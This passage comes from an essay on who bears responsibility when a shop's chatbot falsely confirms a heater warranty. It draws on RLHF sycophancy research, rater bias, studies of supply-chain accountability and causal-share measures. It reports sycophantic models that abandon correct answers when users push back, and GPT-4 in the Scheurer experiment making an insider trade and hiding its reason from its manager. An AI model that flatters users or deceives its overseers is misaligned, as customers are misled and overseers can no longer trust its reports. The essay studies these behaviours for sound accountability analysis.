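Tuning thus multiplies the original odds of a flattering answer by e^(gap/β). Those odds were 20 to 80, or 0.25.

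| β | Tuning multiplies the odds by | Flattering answers after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 0.2 | 7.6 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 58 | 94% |

The raters gave the same ratings in every row, and only the training team's choice of β changed. But without the raters' preference, the gap would be zero and no value of β would increase flattery. The result depends on the ratio of the gap to β. A weaker preference of 55 to 45 at β = 0.1 produces 65% flattering answers, the same as a 60 to 40 preference at β = 0.2.

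How often the original model gave the flattering answer also matters, and that depends on the text authors, the data curators and any earlier training. If the model had given that answer only 1% of the time, tuning at β = 0.1 would have raised the rate to 37% instead of 94%. If it had never given that answer, the rate would have stayed at zero after tuning.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves a general version of this result for any number of possible answers. It also shows that β can affect the direction of the change as well as its size. Suppose that 5% of the correcting answers are excellent, so that raters prefer them to an ordinary correction nine times out of ten. Flattering answers still score higher on average than correcting ones, 0.41 against 0.11. At β = 1, tuning raises the proportion of flattering answers from 20% to 21%. At β = 0.2,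 it cuts the proportion to below 0.1%, because under a weak penalty the highest-scoring answers, which here are corrections, displace the others. A training team that looks only at average scores could therefore predict the wrong direction.

These calculations assume a reward model that fits the ratings exactly and tuning that reaches the mathematical optimum. Neither holds in practice, so Shapira and colleagues also ran experiments. They took factual questions to which a user had attached a guess or an objection, collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each, and scored them with three public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then had a separate model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. On the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, sycophancy increased with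 the number of candidates, and on the other questions it decreased.

One weakness of the experiment is that the agreeing answers came from a model told to be supportive, so the reward models may have partly scored an encouraging style rather than agreement. Another is that the public reward models are smaller than the ones some companies use.

Besides choosing β, the training team can lower the score of every flattering answer. Shapira and colleagues show mathematically that subtracting the right amount stops tuning from increasing sycophancy, but they did not test this in practice. In the two-answer example, the right amount is 0.41, whatever the value of β. The correction requires software that can reliably recognise when an answer endorses a false belief, which is difficult when the user only implies the belief.

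### Errors that don't average out

If one rater is too fond of reassuring answers and another is too harsh on them, their errors cancel out in a large enough set of ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that strain can instead push raters' errors in the same direction. A rater who has read distressing material for weeks may start to prefer answers that comfort the user immediately and unconditionally, and others in the same job may change in the same way.

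Suppose a fifth of the ratings come from people under strain, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer. A preference that would have been 50 to 50 becomes 53 to 47, however many raters the developer hires. The reward gap is about 0.12, which at β = 0.1 more than triples the odds of a comforting answer.

Developers often check ratings by measuring how far raters agree with each other. This catches careless individuals but misses a bias that all the raters share, because raters who make the same mistake still agree. Raters who work for the same contractor, on the same schedule and with the same material, may well share biases. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters in groups of 200. If the correlation within each group were only 0.1, the 1,000 raters would provide about as much evidence as 48 independent ones. The correlation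 makes a shared bias harder to measure, but the bias would exist even if the raters were independent.

The argument is a hypothesis with no data of its own. Nobody has measured the correlation among preference raters, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who do a related but different job. The point about agreement does not depend on strain, though, because a guideline for all raters to favour confident answers could have the same effect. In that case, whoever wrote the guideline would have caused it.

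### How much preference tuning adds in practice

Many researchers have assumed that raters are the main source of sycophancy. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using three open models with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, whose makers had published a copy after each stage of training. Such models go through pre-training, then supervised fine-tuning, which trains them to imitate a curated set of example answers, and then tuning on raters' preferences.

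Yang and colleagues gave each copy three tests, which measured how often it dropped a correct answer when the user objected, sided with the user's stated opinion, and validated people who asked for personal advice. Before preference tuning, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after it. Preference tuning raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points, and left it unchanged or lowered it in the other five. One model's largest rise on the opinion test, 11.7 points, came from a stage after preference tuning that rewards answers software can verify as correct.

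These findings are compatible with the amplification result. Shapira and colleagues found that the scores favoured agreement on a minority of questions, and their theory predicts that tuning will reduce sycophancy on the rest. Tuning can therefore have little effect on overall sycophancy in a test, or even reduce it, while some users get much more flattering answers than before.

The study does change who deserves scrutiny. Depending on the model, the fine-tuning data contained between 7 and 43 times as many examples as the preference data. When the researchers scored each dataset by how strongly it activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy, the top four were fine-tuning datasets for all three models. Somebody on the developer's side chose those examples. In the warranty case, an investigator should therefore ask about the example answers from which the model learned to talk to customers,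 as well as about the raters.

Raters may still have contributed indirectly. Many of the example answers came from other companies' preference-tuned chatbots, so a model trained on them can pick up the preferences of raters who never worked for its developer. Those companies don't publish their training recipes, so Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence. They also caution that the results may not hold for larger models, and that the link between a dataset and the internal pattern does not prove that the dataset caused the behaviour.

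### Operators' instructions

An operator can change a model's answers without training it. Shapira and colleagues gave the same model the same user messages under two system prompts. One prompt told the model to support the user's stance and never correct it, and the other told it to put factual accuracy first. In their example, a user suspects that muscle turns into fat without exercise. The model agrees and invents an explanation under the first prompt, but says this can't happen under the second. The model's training was the same, so the difference in the answers is due to the instructions.

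The shop's instruction to reassure hesitant buyers is much milder than an order never to correct anyone, so it may not have the same effect. The shop could easily check by asking its bot the same questions with and without the instruction.

An experiment by Scheurer and colleagues shows that framing can matter even when nobody asks for a falsehood. They had GPT-4 play an investment manager in a simulation. It received an insider tip, often traded on it and then concealed the reason from its manager. As Yakov Shkolnikov recounts in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, system prompts that ranged from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging the behaviour substantially changed how often the model made the illegal trade, although the opportunity and the pressure to perform stayed the same. Shkolnikov compares such a model to a person reading out a misleading script, who may deceive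 the listener using a strategy that came from the script. On this view, an operator who assigns a chatbot the role of an eager salesman has supplied part of the motive for whatever it says to close a sale.

### Users' questions and clicks

The customer's question already contained the wrong figure, which can measurably affect a model's answer. Yao and colleagues looked at questions that each model answered correctly without a suggestion. When the user added "I think the answer is X", naming a wrong option, the fully trained models switched to that option on 12 to 52% of the questions. When the user said this after the model had answered correctly, the models switched on 61 to 100%.

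The two situations seem to have different origins. Every model already deferred to claims in the question after pre-training, though later training strengthened this tendency in three of the five families. The tendency to abandon an answer in conversation came mostly from the later stages. When the user replied only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models that had only been pre-trained rarely changed a correct answer. Every later version did so more often, and the finished versions abandoned the answers they held least firmly more than half the time.

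The customer's question, "It has ten years, right?", already contained the claim, so the tendency that misled the customer probably comes from the training text, even if later training made it stronger. If the bot had first said two years and then changed its answer to ten when the customer objected, the people who ran the later training stages would have been the more obvious ones to look at.

Even a customer who asks in a neutral tone whether the warranty is ten years may nudge the model towards ten. On one set of questions, merely mentioning an option, as in "One of the listed options is B", had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

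Yao and colleagues also found that training teams can misread their tests for this. A model changes its answer only if a suggestion moves it by more than its original lead over the wrong option. Later training made that lead much larger, so a suggestion in the question changed fewer answers, even though it moved the models just as far. The larger lead makes wrong answers harder to change as well as right ones. A team that counts only changed answers might wrongly conclude that its model has learned to give users' suggestions less weight.

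Users can influence future answers too, if the developer trains the model on their approval clicks. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated sycophantic answers as better, trusted the sycophantic models more and were more willing to use them again. A click also comes too early to show whether the answer was true. The heater customer would probably have clicked "helpful" that day, and would have learned of the mistake only if the heater had broken down in its third year.

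Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that ratings are most biased when the person who asked the question also judges the answer, because a user with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer an answer that agrees with it. This fits their remark that developers, including OpenAI after a GPT-4o update in April 2025, have attributed some lapses to giving short-term approval too much weight.

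### What experiments have isolated

To isolate a contribution, researchers have to change it while holding everything else fixed. This is easiest with what users and operators contribute. A researcher can add or delete one line of a question or system prompt and run the same model again, so any consistent difference in the answers must come from that line. The planted-document experiments isolated the effect of deliberately written training text by training models with and without it. Shapira and colleagues isolated one part of the tuning process by picking the best-scoring of several answers from an unchanged model.

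The comparisons between stages of training are weaker evidence about what each person contributed. They show when a tendency appeared but not which change caused it, because each stage brings new data, a new objective and more training at once. A stage also does not correspond to one contributor. Fine-tuning involves the people who wrote or generated the example answers, those who selected them and the team that decided how long to train on them. Comparing the published models does not separate these people's effects.

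Other effects are inferred. Common misconceptions in the training text very plausibly cause models to repeat them, but TruthfulQA tested finished models and did not retrain any without those misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues found a pattern in what raters preferred, but did not show how much that preference changed a commercial product. The influence of raters under strain is a hypothesis, and the influence of approval clicks is a reasonable guess from how people rate flattery.

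Some contributions to the heater answer are therefore much easier to check than others. The shop could rerun the customer's question in an afternoon, once without the wrong figure and once without the instruction to reassure buyers. Finding out what the raters added would mean collecting new ratings and tuning the model again, which only the developer could do.

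## Ignorance, pressure and replaceability as excuses

People who helped cause a bad outcome in an organisation tend to excuse themselves by saying that they didn't know, that they had no choice, or that someone else would have done it anyway. Thompson accepts ignorance and lack of choice as excuses in some cases, though fewer than people claim, but he does not accept replaceability.

### When ignorance and pressure excuse

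People who plead ignorance claim they did not know that a certain description applied to their action. The shop's manager knew that the bot was instructed to reassure hesitant buyers, but may not have known that the instructions would help to mislead one. Thompson holds that such ignorance excuses people unless it is deliberate (they avoided finding out so that they could later deny knowing) or negligent (they ought to have found out and didn't). How much an official ought to find out depends partly on how important the outcome is to society and on whether blame would deter others. A hospital should therefore check what its chatbot tells patients about doses more carefully than a shop checks what its bot tells buyers about heaters.

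A person can be at fault without having foreseen the particular mistake. An oil executive may have had no idea that one drilling team would neglect certain procedures. In Thompson's view, the executive is still at fault if mistakes of that kind were probable, for instance because there were strong incentives to finish the job quickly.

Whether someone can plead ignorance then depends largely on how broadly one describes the kind of mistake. Everybody knows that chatbots sometimes produce false statements, so nobody who dealt with a chatbot could plead ignorance of that, but almost everybody could if the kind were "tells a customer that this heater has a ten-year warranty". Thompson expects officials to take reasonable precautions against common faults, which suggests that the description should be specific enough for someone to take a precaution against the mistake. "Agrees with a customer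 who has the wrong figure" meets this standard, because a developer or a shop can test for it.

Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they did not choose their options, not that somebody physically forced them. Thompson compares them to Aristotle's sea captain, who must throw the cargo overboard or let the ship sink. The captain is not to blame for the storm but does choose how to respond to it. Similarly, government regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water, but they could still have insisted that the companies spend more on safety. Having only bad options limits a person's responsibility but does not remove it, so an investigator has to work out which options the person realistically had.

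### Why being replaceable is no excuse

The developer might point out that the shop could have bought a similar chatbot from a rival, which had not tested its chatbot's product claims either. The customer would have received the same false answer. Thompson notes that this excuse is more common in official life than in personal life, because people in organisations are often interchangeable.

He objects that if the excuse works for one company, it works for all of them, and nobody is responsible. The developer says the rival would have been responsible, but the rival could say the same of the developer or of a third company.

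If a defender accepts that result, the developer would be claiming that there was never any responsibility to shift, after first shifting it to a substitute. The result is also odd because it makes people less responsible when others are willing to do the same wrong. A careless developer would have an excuse only if it had a careless rival. These objections do not depend on the formal tests philosophers have devised for outcomes with more than one sufficient cause.

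Whether someone is replaceable affects what they should do. If a rival would have supplied the same bot, refusing to sell would not have protected this customer. "If I leave, somebody worse will take over" can also be a good reason to stay in a job. But a person who gives that reason is claiming to have acted rightly, which is a justification rather than an excuse. The justification holds only if they do the job better than their replacement would have.

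### The six contributors

Replaceability therefore excuses none of the contributors to the heater answer, but ignorance and pressure excuse some of them, depending on what each could have known and changed.

| Contributor | What they could know | What they could change | Excuse that survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text authors | That their posts misled their own readers | The wording of their posts | Ignorance, if they wrote before language models existed |
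| Data curators | That sellers' sites often exaggerate | Which sites to keep | Ignorance of individual posts, but not of the kind of site |
| Raters | Which answer sounded better, but often not which was true | Their own ratings, within the guidelines | Ignorance and pressure, unless they knew the answer was false |
| Training team | That some customers would suggest wrong figures | Tests, tuning and release | None for the team as a whole |
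| Operator | The true warranty, and how its bot answered | The bot's instructions and the documents it could use | Ignorance of why the model flattered, but not of how it answered |
| User | That the bot could be wrong | The wording of the question, and whether to check the answer | Ignorance, for an ordinary purchase |

The training team has the weakest excuse. It may have been under pressure to meet a launch date, but it could still have told shops that nobody had tested the model's product claims. The curators have a partial excuse, because nobody can read billions of documents. They could not have known about each exaggerated post, but they could have known which sites were likely to contain such posts.

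### Writers before and after scraping

A seller who exaggerated a warranty on a web page in 2005 could not have known that a company would later use the page to train a chatbot. That ignorance excuses the seller for their part in the chatbot's answer about the heater, but not for misleading their own customers, which is a separate wrong with different victims. Another seller, whose heaters did have a ten-year warranty, may also have contributed to the answer without doing anything wrong.

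A marketing agency might publish several hundred pages in 2026 claiming that heaters normally come with ten-year warranties, hoping that developers will scrape them (collect them automatically) for training. The agency wouldn't know which customers its pages would mislead, but it would intend the kind of mistake that occurred. It also couldn't assume that its pages were too few to matter, since a few hundred planted documents altered a model's behaviour in the 2025 experiments, although that change was harmless. If the agency replied that its competitors plant such pages too, it would only be claiming to be replaceable.

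Most people who write online today fall in between. They know that companies train models on public text, but they write for human readers. Someone who jokes on a forum that his heater has a hundred-year warranty can foresee that a model might learn from the joke. That doesn't make him negligent, because the only sure precaution would be to stop joking in public, which is too much to ask. A seller who exaggerates today has less of an excuse, because the precaution is to tell the truth, which the seller owed to readers anyway.

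### Raters on piece rates

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, report that AI companies often outsource parts of production, such as cleaning and labelling data, to low-paid and insecure workers in the Global South. The companies use specialist contractors or online marketplaces such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Outsourcing appeals to them partly because weaker labour and privacy laws in some countries lower their legal risk. The paper covers data work in general, not the comparison of chatbot answers, but a contractor can organise comparisons in the same way.

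Suppose a contractor pays 20 cents per comparison and instructs raters to prefer the friendlier and more confident answer. At one comparison a minute, a rater earns $12 an hour. Looking up the facts would add three minutes per comparison and cut that to $3 an hour. The rater, who doesn't have the shop's product page, sees "yes, ten years" next to "no, two years" and chooses "yes".

This ignorance is not negligent, because neither the screen nor the pay gave the rater a reasonable chance to find out. Job pressure narrows the rater's options but may not remove them all. If the rater can press a "can't tell" button without penalty, they should. If the contractor withholds the fee, or drops raters who press the button too often, it would be harsh to blame a rater for not pressing it. If the product page is on the screen, a rater who chooses "ten years" knows that the answer is false and can plead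 only pressure. The strength of that excuse depends on what the rater would have lost by marking the true answer as better.

The conditions that excuse the rater are grounds for blaming the people who set them. Thompson's oil executive should have known that incentives to work fast make careless work likely. The people who chose to pay per comparison and leave out the product page should have known the same about ratings.

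### The accountability horizon

Cobbe and colleagues use the term "accountability horizon" for the point in a supply chain beyond which an actor cannot see. An organisation can generally identify the companies it deals with directly, and perhaps the companies they deal with, but it may know nothing about anyone further away. The shop in the warranty case knows the developer and might be able to find out which contractor hired the raters, but it has no way of knowing who the raters were. A rater knows the contractor and perhaps the developer, but not the shop.

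People can know who else is involved in a system without knowing what those others are doing. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that in many cases nobody knows enough about both how a system is made and how it is used to assess its risks reliably.

A developer who cannot see how a chatbot is being used has a good excuse for not knowing about particular people and events, but a weaker one for not foreseeing a kind of mistake. Suppose a shop fails to give its chatbot the warranty terms. The developer could not see that this shop had left them out, but answering customers' questions is an ordinary use of a chatbot, and it was likely that some shop would be careless about it. The developer would have a better claim not to have foreseen the risk if the shop had used the bot for something very unusual, such as translating the safety manual for an industrial boiler.

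Cobbe and colleagues also argue that providers of AI services structure supply chains in ways that increase their profits and reduce their accountability. A provider runs the model on infrastructure that it controls, so it keeps control of the model after customers start using it. Its contract includes the usual disclaimers of liability and typically lets it change or withdraw the service at will. It charges customers for each request, but typically makes few if any checks on who they are or what they intend.

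A company that deliberately avoids learning about the rest of its supply chain cannot use its ignorance as an excuse. The paper's evidence about contracts and incentives shows who benefits from this ignorance, but it is not enough to show that anyone arranged it on purpose. Some of it would exist even among scrupulous firms, which buy components from each other partly to avoid having to understand everything themselves. However, an investigator does not have to prove intent, since negligent ignorance is no excuse either. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that providers could ask new customers about their purposes, much as financial firms do. A developer that could easily have asked but did not has a weak excuse.

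### An operator that can't inspect the model

The shop can say that it could not have discovered a fault inside someone else's model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a business may not know about risks its suppliers have created. The suppliers may withhold what they know, most likely for commercial reasons. They may not realise they have created a risk. Or the risk may come from the way several suppliers' components interact, and appear only once the business starts using the system. The paper still proposes that the business using the AI remain the main responsible party, but with clearer recognition of what the suppliers contributed.

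That seems right for the warranty case, because the shop knew the true warranty and didn't need to know why the model behaved as it did. It could have asked the bot about twenty of its products, suggested a wrong figure each time, and compared the answers with its product pages.

The shop has a better excuse if the model changes after testing. Cobbe and colleagues point out that providers regularly update their models and that customers such as the shop may not be able to reassess them. Suppose the shop tested its bot in March and got correct answers, and the developer replaced the model in May without telling anyone. If the bot misled a shopper the following week, the shop's ignorance would be reasonable, and the developer would have to explain why it gave no notice. If the shop had ignored an announcement of the change, its excuse would fail again.

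The shop might also plead pressure, because the developer offered its contract on a take-it-or-leave-it basis and every competitor already had a chatbot. That pressure may explain why the shop accepted the contract, but not why it told the bot to reassure people without giving the bot the warranty terms. The shop could also have had the bot pass warranty questions to staff.

### Where developers place responsibility

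For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, the preprint of their 2023 article, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 AI engineers in companies, universities and open-source projects. The engineers consistently acknowledged that AI could cause harm, but almost always saw dealing with that harm as someone else's job, usually someone outside their own team.

One compared himself to a maker of pipe-making equipment whose customer uses the pipe for gun barrels. Another had built a translation demonstration from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the underlying software, expected the next engineer to know about bias, and thought the final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. A third led a technical team that made virtual-reality software for defence clients. He was glad to have programme managers between him and the users, and said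 the company was changing its process to keep him out of conversations with customers.

The last of these comes close to deliberate ignorance. The translation engineer is harder to judge, because Widder and Nafus thought he was stating what he believed were facts, not trying to escape blame. They describe this kind of ignorance as socially organised, meaning that a workplace treats one piece of code as an engineer's proper concern and everything beyond it as someone else's. The same engineers could see harms clearly when they stepped outside that role. One found it hard to answer friends who asked whether his work helped drones kill people, because he knew AI had been used in that way. An engineer can sincerely believe that a problem is someone else's job and still be negligent, although the employer who taught them to think so shares the fault.

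If everyone passes responsibility down the chain, it ends up with the customer. *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019) found that developers left the main responsibility to the user, regardless of how much responsibility they themselves showed.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) reports 57 interviews with AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. When discussing who was responsible for AI's effects on society, the interviewees most often pointed to the data. One said that responsibility did not necessarily lie with any specific group, but then suggested that only developers who knew the data pipeline could remove a bias. Another insisted that developers could not "blindly close our eyes" and blame the input. When the interviewees discussed trade-offs, such as fairness against accuracy, they consistently left the choice to other people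 and institutions.

Blaming the data for the heater answer would ignore the curators who selected that data and the team that trained a model on it. Neither study used a representative sample, and the most recent interviews are from 2023, so the studies are better evidence of how developers reason about responsibility than of how many reason this way today.

### Engineers who object

Suppose an engineer on the training team asks for time to test the model's product claims. The manager refuses because of the launch date, and the engineer keeps working.

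The engineer objected, so they knew about the risk and can't plead ignorance. A colleague who never thought about product claims can't plead ignorance either, because under the rule on negligence they should have thought about them. Without that rule, people would have a reason not to look for problems.

The engineer can still plead pressure. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 people about ethical concerns with software they had worked on, and interviewed 21 of them. One had to write code that rounded off the map coordinates of properties, which he thought would wrongly deny some people insurance. He proposed that the software return "maybe" for properties close to a boundary, so that someone could check them. The client told him she didn't care, his manager threatened to fire him, and he resigned.

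Not everyone is free to do that. Interviewees mentioned dependants and medical conditions, and one explained that Indian engineers on American work visas may have to leave the country if they don't find a new job quickly. Such pressure strengthens the excuse, and the volitional criterion allows for this because it comes in degrees. *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) adds that executives can keep engineers from understanding the full scope of their work, and that those who do protest often resign or are replaced without changing the company's course. Misgivings are common. In a survey of 421 developers reported in IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), over half admitted having regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

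People often have options between obeying and leaving. An engineer working on hospital software told his manager that he would rather be fired than release a rushed update that could endanger patients, and management reconsidered whether the update was needed. In the warranty case, the engineer could have put the objection in writing or asked the developer to warn shops that the claims were untested. An engineer who did both would bear little blame, while one who objected once and then helped advertise the bot as an expert on every product would bear much more.

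An engineer may also decide to stay because the company would hire a replacement. One respondent in the survey by Widder and colleagues saw this happen, and felt afterwards that it would have been ethically better to take the contract and do the work badly. But a contractor who resigned from another project heard that the client had cancelled it, and a third engineer thought his departure had probably doomed a project because nobody else there was a competent developer. These cases show that engineers can be wrong to assume they are replaceable, but they don't show how often resignation works, because the participants chose to take part.

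### A user who saw a warning

Suppose the customer read the line "This assistant can make mistakes" under the chat window before asking about the heater. It may seem that the customer, like the training team, should have expected a false answer.

But the warning gives the customer much less information than the team had or could easily have obtained. It gives no reason to think that any particular answer is likely to be false, and it does not mention that the bot tends to agree with whatever figure the customer suggests. A customer who knew that could have asked "How long is the warranty?" instead of suggesting a figure.

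The customer could also have checked the product page, but whether they should have depends on what was at stake. For one $60 heater, asking the shop's own assistant is a reasonable way to check. A landlord ordering 200 heaters ought to read the warranty. Even then, the landlord's carelessness might reduce what they could fairly claim from the shop, but it would not excuse the shop for misleading them. The warning weakens the shop's own plea of ignorance, since the shop knew about the problem when it posted it.

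### The harm that individual faults don't cover

Blaming everyone who deserves it may still not account for all of the harm, as Thompson concedes for large disasters. Valid excuses are part of the reason. If pressure excuses a rater, the people who set the pay and the guidelines can often be held responsible for the rating, but if ignorance excuses a seller who wrote in 2005, there may be nobody else to hold responsible.

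Scale can also make the faults look small beside the harm. Suppose 2,000 shops use the same model and each misleads 50 customers about a warranty. Each shop has wronged 50 people, while the training team has contributed to 100,000 false beliefs by leaving out one set of tests. It is not obvious that these faults fail to account for all the harm, because the team knew that many shops would use its model, and a small omission can be a serious fault when so much depends on it.

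The remainder is clearer when contributions interact in a way that nobody could have expected. If 1,000 customers each suggest a wrong warranty period to a shop's bot, an ordinary model with neutral instructions might mislead 10 of them. A more flattering model alone might raise this to 40, an instruction to reassure buyers alone to 30, and both together to 400. The developer could have discovered the 30 extra cases due to its model, and the shop the 20 due to its instruction. Nobody is to blame for the remaining 340 of the 390 extra cases if nobody could reasonably have tested the combination.

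*No One to Blame* (2026) lists nine conditions under which AI accountability cannot be achieved, and argues that sharing responsibility within an organisation can dilute accountability until no single actor can be identified as answerable. A remainder doesn't support so strong a claim. In the example, the developer and the shop still answer for the 50 cases they could have discovered separately. In the original warranty case they answer for more, because the shop could have tested the combination on its own website. Once customers have complained, neither can plead ignorance about the next case.

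## Dividing responsibility by causal share

A simple proposal is to hold each contributor without a valid excuse responsible in proportion to how much they contributed. This requires a causal share, a number meant to express how much of an outcome is due to one contributor. Courts could use such numbers when, for instance, several firms have discharged waste into the same river and nobody can trace any part of the damage to a particular firm.

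Philosophers disagree about whether causation comes in degrees. Demirtas (2022) argues in *Causation comes in degrees* that it does, citing ordinary questions such as which of two factories contributed more to a river's pollution. Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) think, in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, that such talk makes sense without degrees of causation, because other things that do come in degrees can explain it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré accepted phrases like "the main cause" but thought them unavoidably vague. Braham and van Hees (2009) reply in *Degrees of Causation* that such phrases don't explain what makes one cause greater than another, and they look for something to count.

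### The NESS test

Suppose five raters compare the two answers to the heater question, and the answer most of them choose goes into the training data. All five choose the flattering answer. If any one of them had chosen differently, the result would have been the same. By the simple test that a cause is something without which the outcome would not have happened, none of the raters caused the result, which can't be right.

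The NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set", avoids this result. Under this test, an act counts as a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without that act. Any three of the five votes for the flattering answer were sufficient, and no two would have been. Each rater's vote belonged to several sets of three, so all five votes count as causes.

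Because an act either passes the test or fails it, Braham and van Hees measure degrees of causation by counting how many sufficient sets depend on each act. A release committee of five could use the voting rule from one of their examples, approving a model if its first member votes for release or if at least three of the other four do. If all five vote for release, the first member's vote is critical in 11 sufficient sets: alone (1 set), with any one of the others (4 sets), and with any two of them (6 sets). Each other member's vote is critical in 3. Dividing each count by the total of 23 gives the first member a 48% share and each of the others 13%.

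A stricter version of the test, common in the legal literature, allows only sets in which every element is necessary. The first member's vote then counts only in the set that contains no other vote, while each of the other votes still counts in three sets. The first member's share becomes 1/13 and each of the others' becomes 3/13, even though the first member could do alone what would take three of the others. Braham and van Hees therefore prefer the looser version.

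### How close an act came to being decisive

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility as 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes that would have made the act decisive. An act that was already decisive has *k* = 0 and therefore a degree of 1, while an act that was not a cause has a degree of 0.

If the five raters vote 5 to 0, two of them must switch before any remaining vote decides the result, so each rater's degree of responsibility is 1/3.

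| Vote for the flattering answer | Other votes that must change | Degree for each majority rater | Sum over the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2 | 1/3 | 1⅔ |
| 4 to 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 3 to 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The last column shows that these degrees are not shares of a whole, because they don't add up to the same total every time. Someone who used them to divide $300 of compensation in the 3 to 2 case would charge each of the three raters the full $300. Chockler and Halpern concede that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name. They also note that a winning voter in a 100 to 99 election might reasonably feel less responsible than the only voter in a 1 to 0 election, although both have a degree of 1.

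The degree also depends on how much detail the description includes. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, and Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. A description that includes only the two throws gives each of them a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0, and Suzy's rises to 1 as long as one allows that Billy, a perfect shot, might have missed.

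Suppose a shop's chatbot retrieves a forum post that claims a ten-year warranty and copies the figure, but its model has a tendency to say "ten years" and would have done so without the post. Whether that tendency counts as a cause depends on whether the investigator knows about the copying. Someone who sees only the question and the answer can't tell whether the bot copied the post.

### Shapley values for the heater answer

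These measures are designed for cases like votes, in which the same combination of acts always produces the same result. A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so a calculation for the heater answer has to use probabilities. Suppose an investigator can switch three factors on and off: the habit of flattery the model learned from ratings, the shop's instruction to reassure buyers, and the wrong figure in the customer's question. The probabilities below are invented.

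| Factors present | Chance of a false assurance |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Habit | 0.10 |
| Instruction | 0.10 |
| Question | 0 |
| Habit and instruction | 0.40 |
| Habit and question | 0.30 |
| Instruction and question | 0.10 |
| All three | 0.60 |

Measuring each factor by how far the chance falls without it counts joint effects more than once. Removing the habit, for example, also removes whatever it did in combination with the other factors. The chance falls by 0.50 without the habit, by 0.30 without the instruction, and by 0.20 without the leading question. These figures add up to 1.00, although there was only a chance of 0.60 to divide. Measuring what each factor does by itself leaves joint effects out, so the figures of 0.10, 0.10 and 0 add up to only 0.20.

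In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the gains from cooperation. To apply it to a deceptive output, one adds the contributing factors one at a time, notes how much each raises the chance of that output, and averages that amount over every possible order. This average is the factor's Shapley value.

| Order in which factors arrive | Habit adds | Instruction adds | Question adds |
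|---|---|---|---|
| Habit, instruction, question | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Habit, question, instruction | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Instruction, habit, question | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Instruction, question, habit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Question, habit, instruction | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Question, instruction, habit | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The averages add up to 0.60. Half of that chance is due to the habit, a third to the instruction and a sixth to the question.

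Shapley proved that only his method satisfies four conditions together. The shares must add up to the total. Factors that always make the same difference must get equal shares, and a factor that never makes a difference must get nothing. Finally, if one adds two problems together, each factor's share must be the sum of its shares in the separate problems.

Braham and van Hees reject the last condition for single events. Combining two situations creates a new set of causal relations, and they see no reason why the new shares should follow from the old ones. Their objection seems weaker when one divides chances. The expected number of customers misled on Monday and Tuesday is Monday's expected number plus Tuesday's, and it is natural for the shares to add up in the same way.

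The number of experiments is a more practical difficulty. Three factors require eight measurements, but six would require 64, and the developer would have to retrain models for many of them.

### Raising the chance of an answer without causing it

Dividing the chance correctly still does not establish what caused this particular answer. Braham and van Hees cite an example by the philosopher David Lewis in which two aeroplanes carry bombs and only one bomb goes off. A newspaper then prints the headline "Airline Bomb Disaster". The unexploded bomb had raised the chance of that headline but did not cause it.

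The customer's question could be like the unexploded bomb. Suppose, for simplicity, that the chatbot's software draws a random number between 0 and 1 and gives the false assurance if the number is below the probability in the table. Once the number is known, the outcome no longer depends on chance, and one can apply the NESS test.

| Number drawn | Smallest sets of factors sufficient for the false assurance | Is the question a cause? |
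|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Habit alone, or instruction alone | No |
| 0.10 to 0.30 | Habit and instruction, or habit and question | Yes |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | Habit and instruction | No |
| 0.40 to 0.60 | All three | Yes |

The habit and the instruction are causes in every row. The question is a cause in only two rows, which cover two thirds of the draws that produce a false assurance. In the remaining third, the customer still has a Shapley value of 0.10 for an answer that the question did not help cause. An investigator who had kept the random number could tell which row applied. Without it, the investigator can say only that the question was probably a cause.

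### Who counts as one party

Any of the three factors in the calculation may involve more than one person. The instruction, for instance, may have needed an employee to write it and a manager to approve it. If the shop could not have used the instruction without both of them, one can count them separately and repeat the calculation with four factors. If either could have put it in place alone, the result is different again.

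| Party | Shop as one party | Writer and approver, both needed | Writer and approver, either enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit | 0.300 | 0.267 | 0.333 |
| Shop in total | 0.200 | 0.233 | 0.167 |
| Question | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

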